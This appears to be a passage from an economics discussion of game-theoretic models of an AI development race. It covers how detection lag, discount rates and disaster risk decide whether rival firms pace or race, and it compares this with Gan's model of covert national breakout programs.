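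In one version, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its models. A firm that discovers cheating races from then on. The table gives the longest lag at which pacing can hold if firms discount the future at 30% a year. A firm's profits grow at 20% a year if it races and shrink at 10% a year if its rival does. Safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety.

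| Yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

When the risk is low, firms race even if they can see each other's progress almost immediately. Pacing can hold without timely detection when the risk is high, because a firm that races endangers its own profits. But high risk does not guarantee restraint, since both firms racing is still an equilibrium however long detection takes.

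With a 7.5% risk, lowering the discount rate from 30% to 20% lengthens the tolerable lag from 2.7 to 4.3 years. A firm that cheats in this model gains a lasting lead, but the lag limits the size of that lead, and the rival can still respond by racing. The cheater then faces competition and the risk of disaster for as long as the firms survive, and patient firms give these later harms more weight. In Gan's game, by contrast, the rival cannot respond to a successful breakout.

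The two models also differ on what happens when the risk is very high. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced AI, so a firm racing alone runs the same risk as two firms racing together. Gan assumes that one program is safer than two, so a country attempting a secret breakout has less to fear than it would in an open race. A hurried covert program, with few outsiders able to check its work, might be as dangerous as a race. That would deter a government that believed it, but not one confident that it could control whatever it built.
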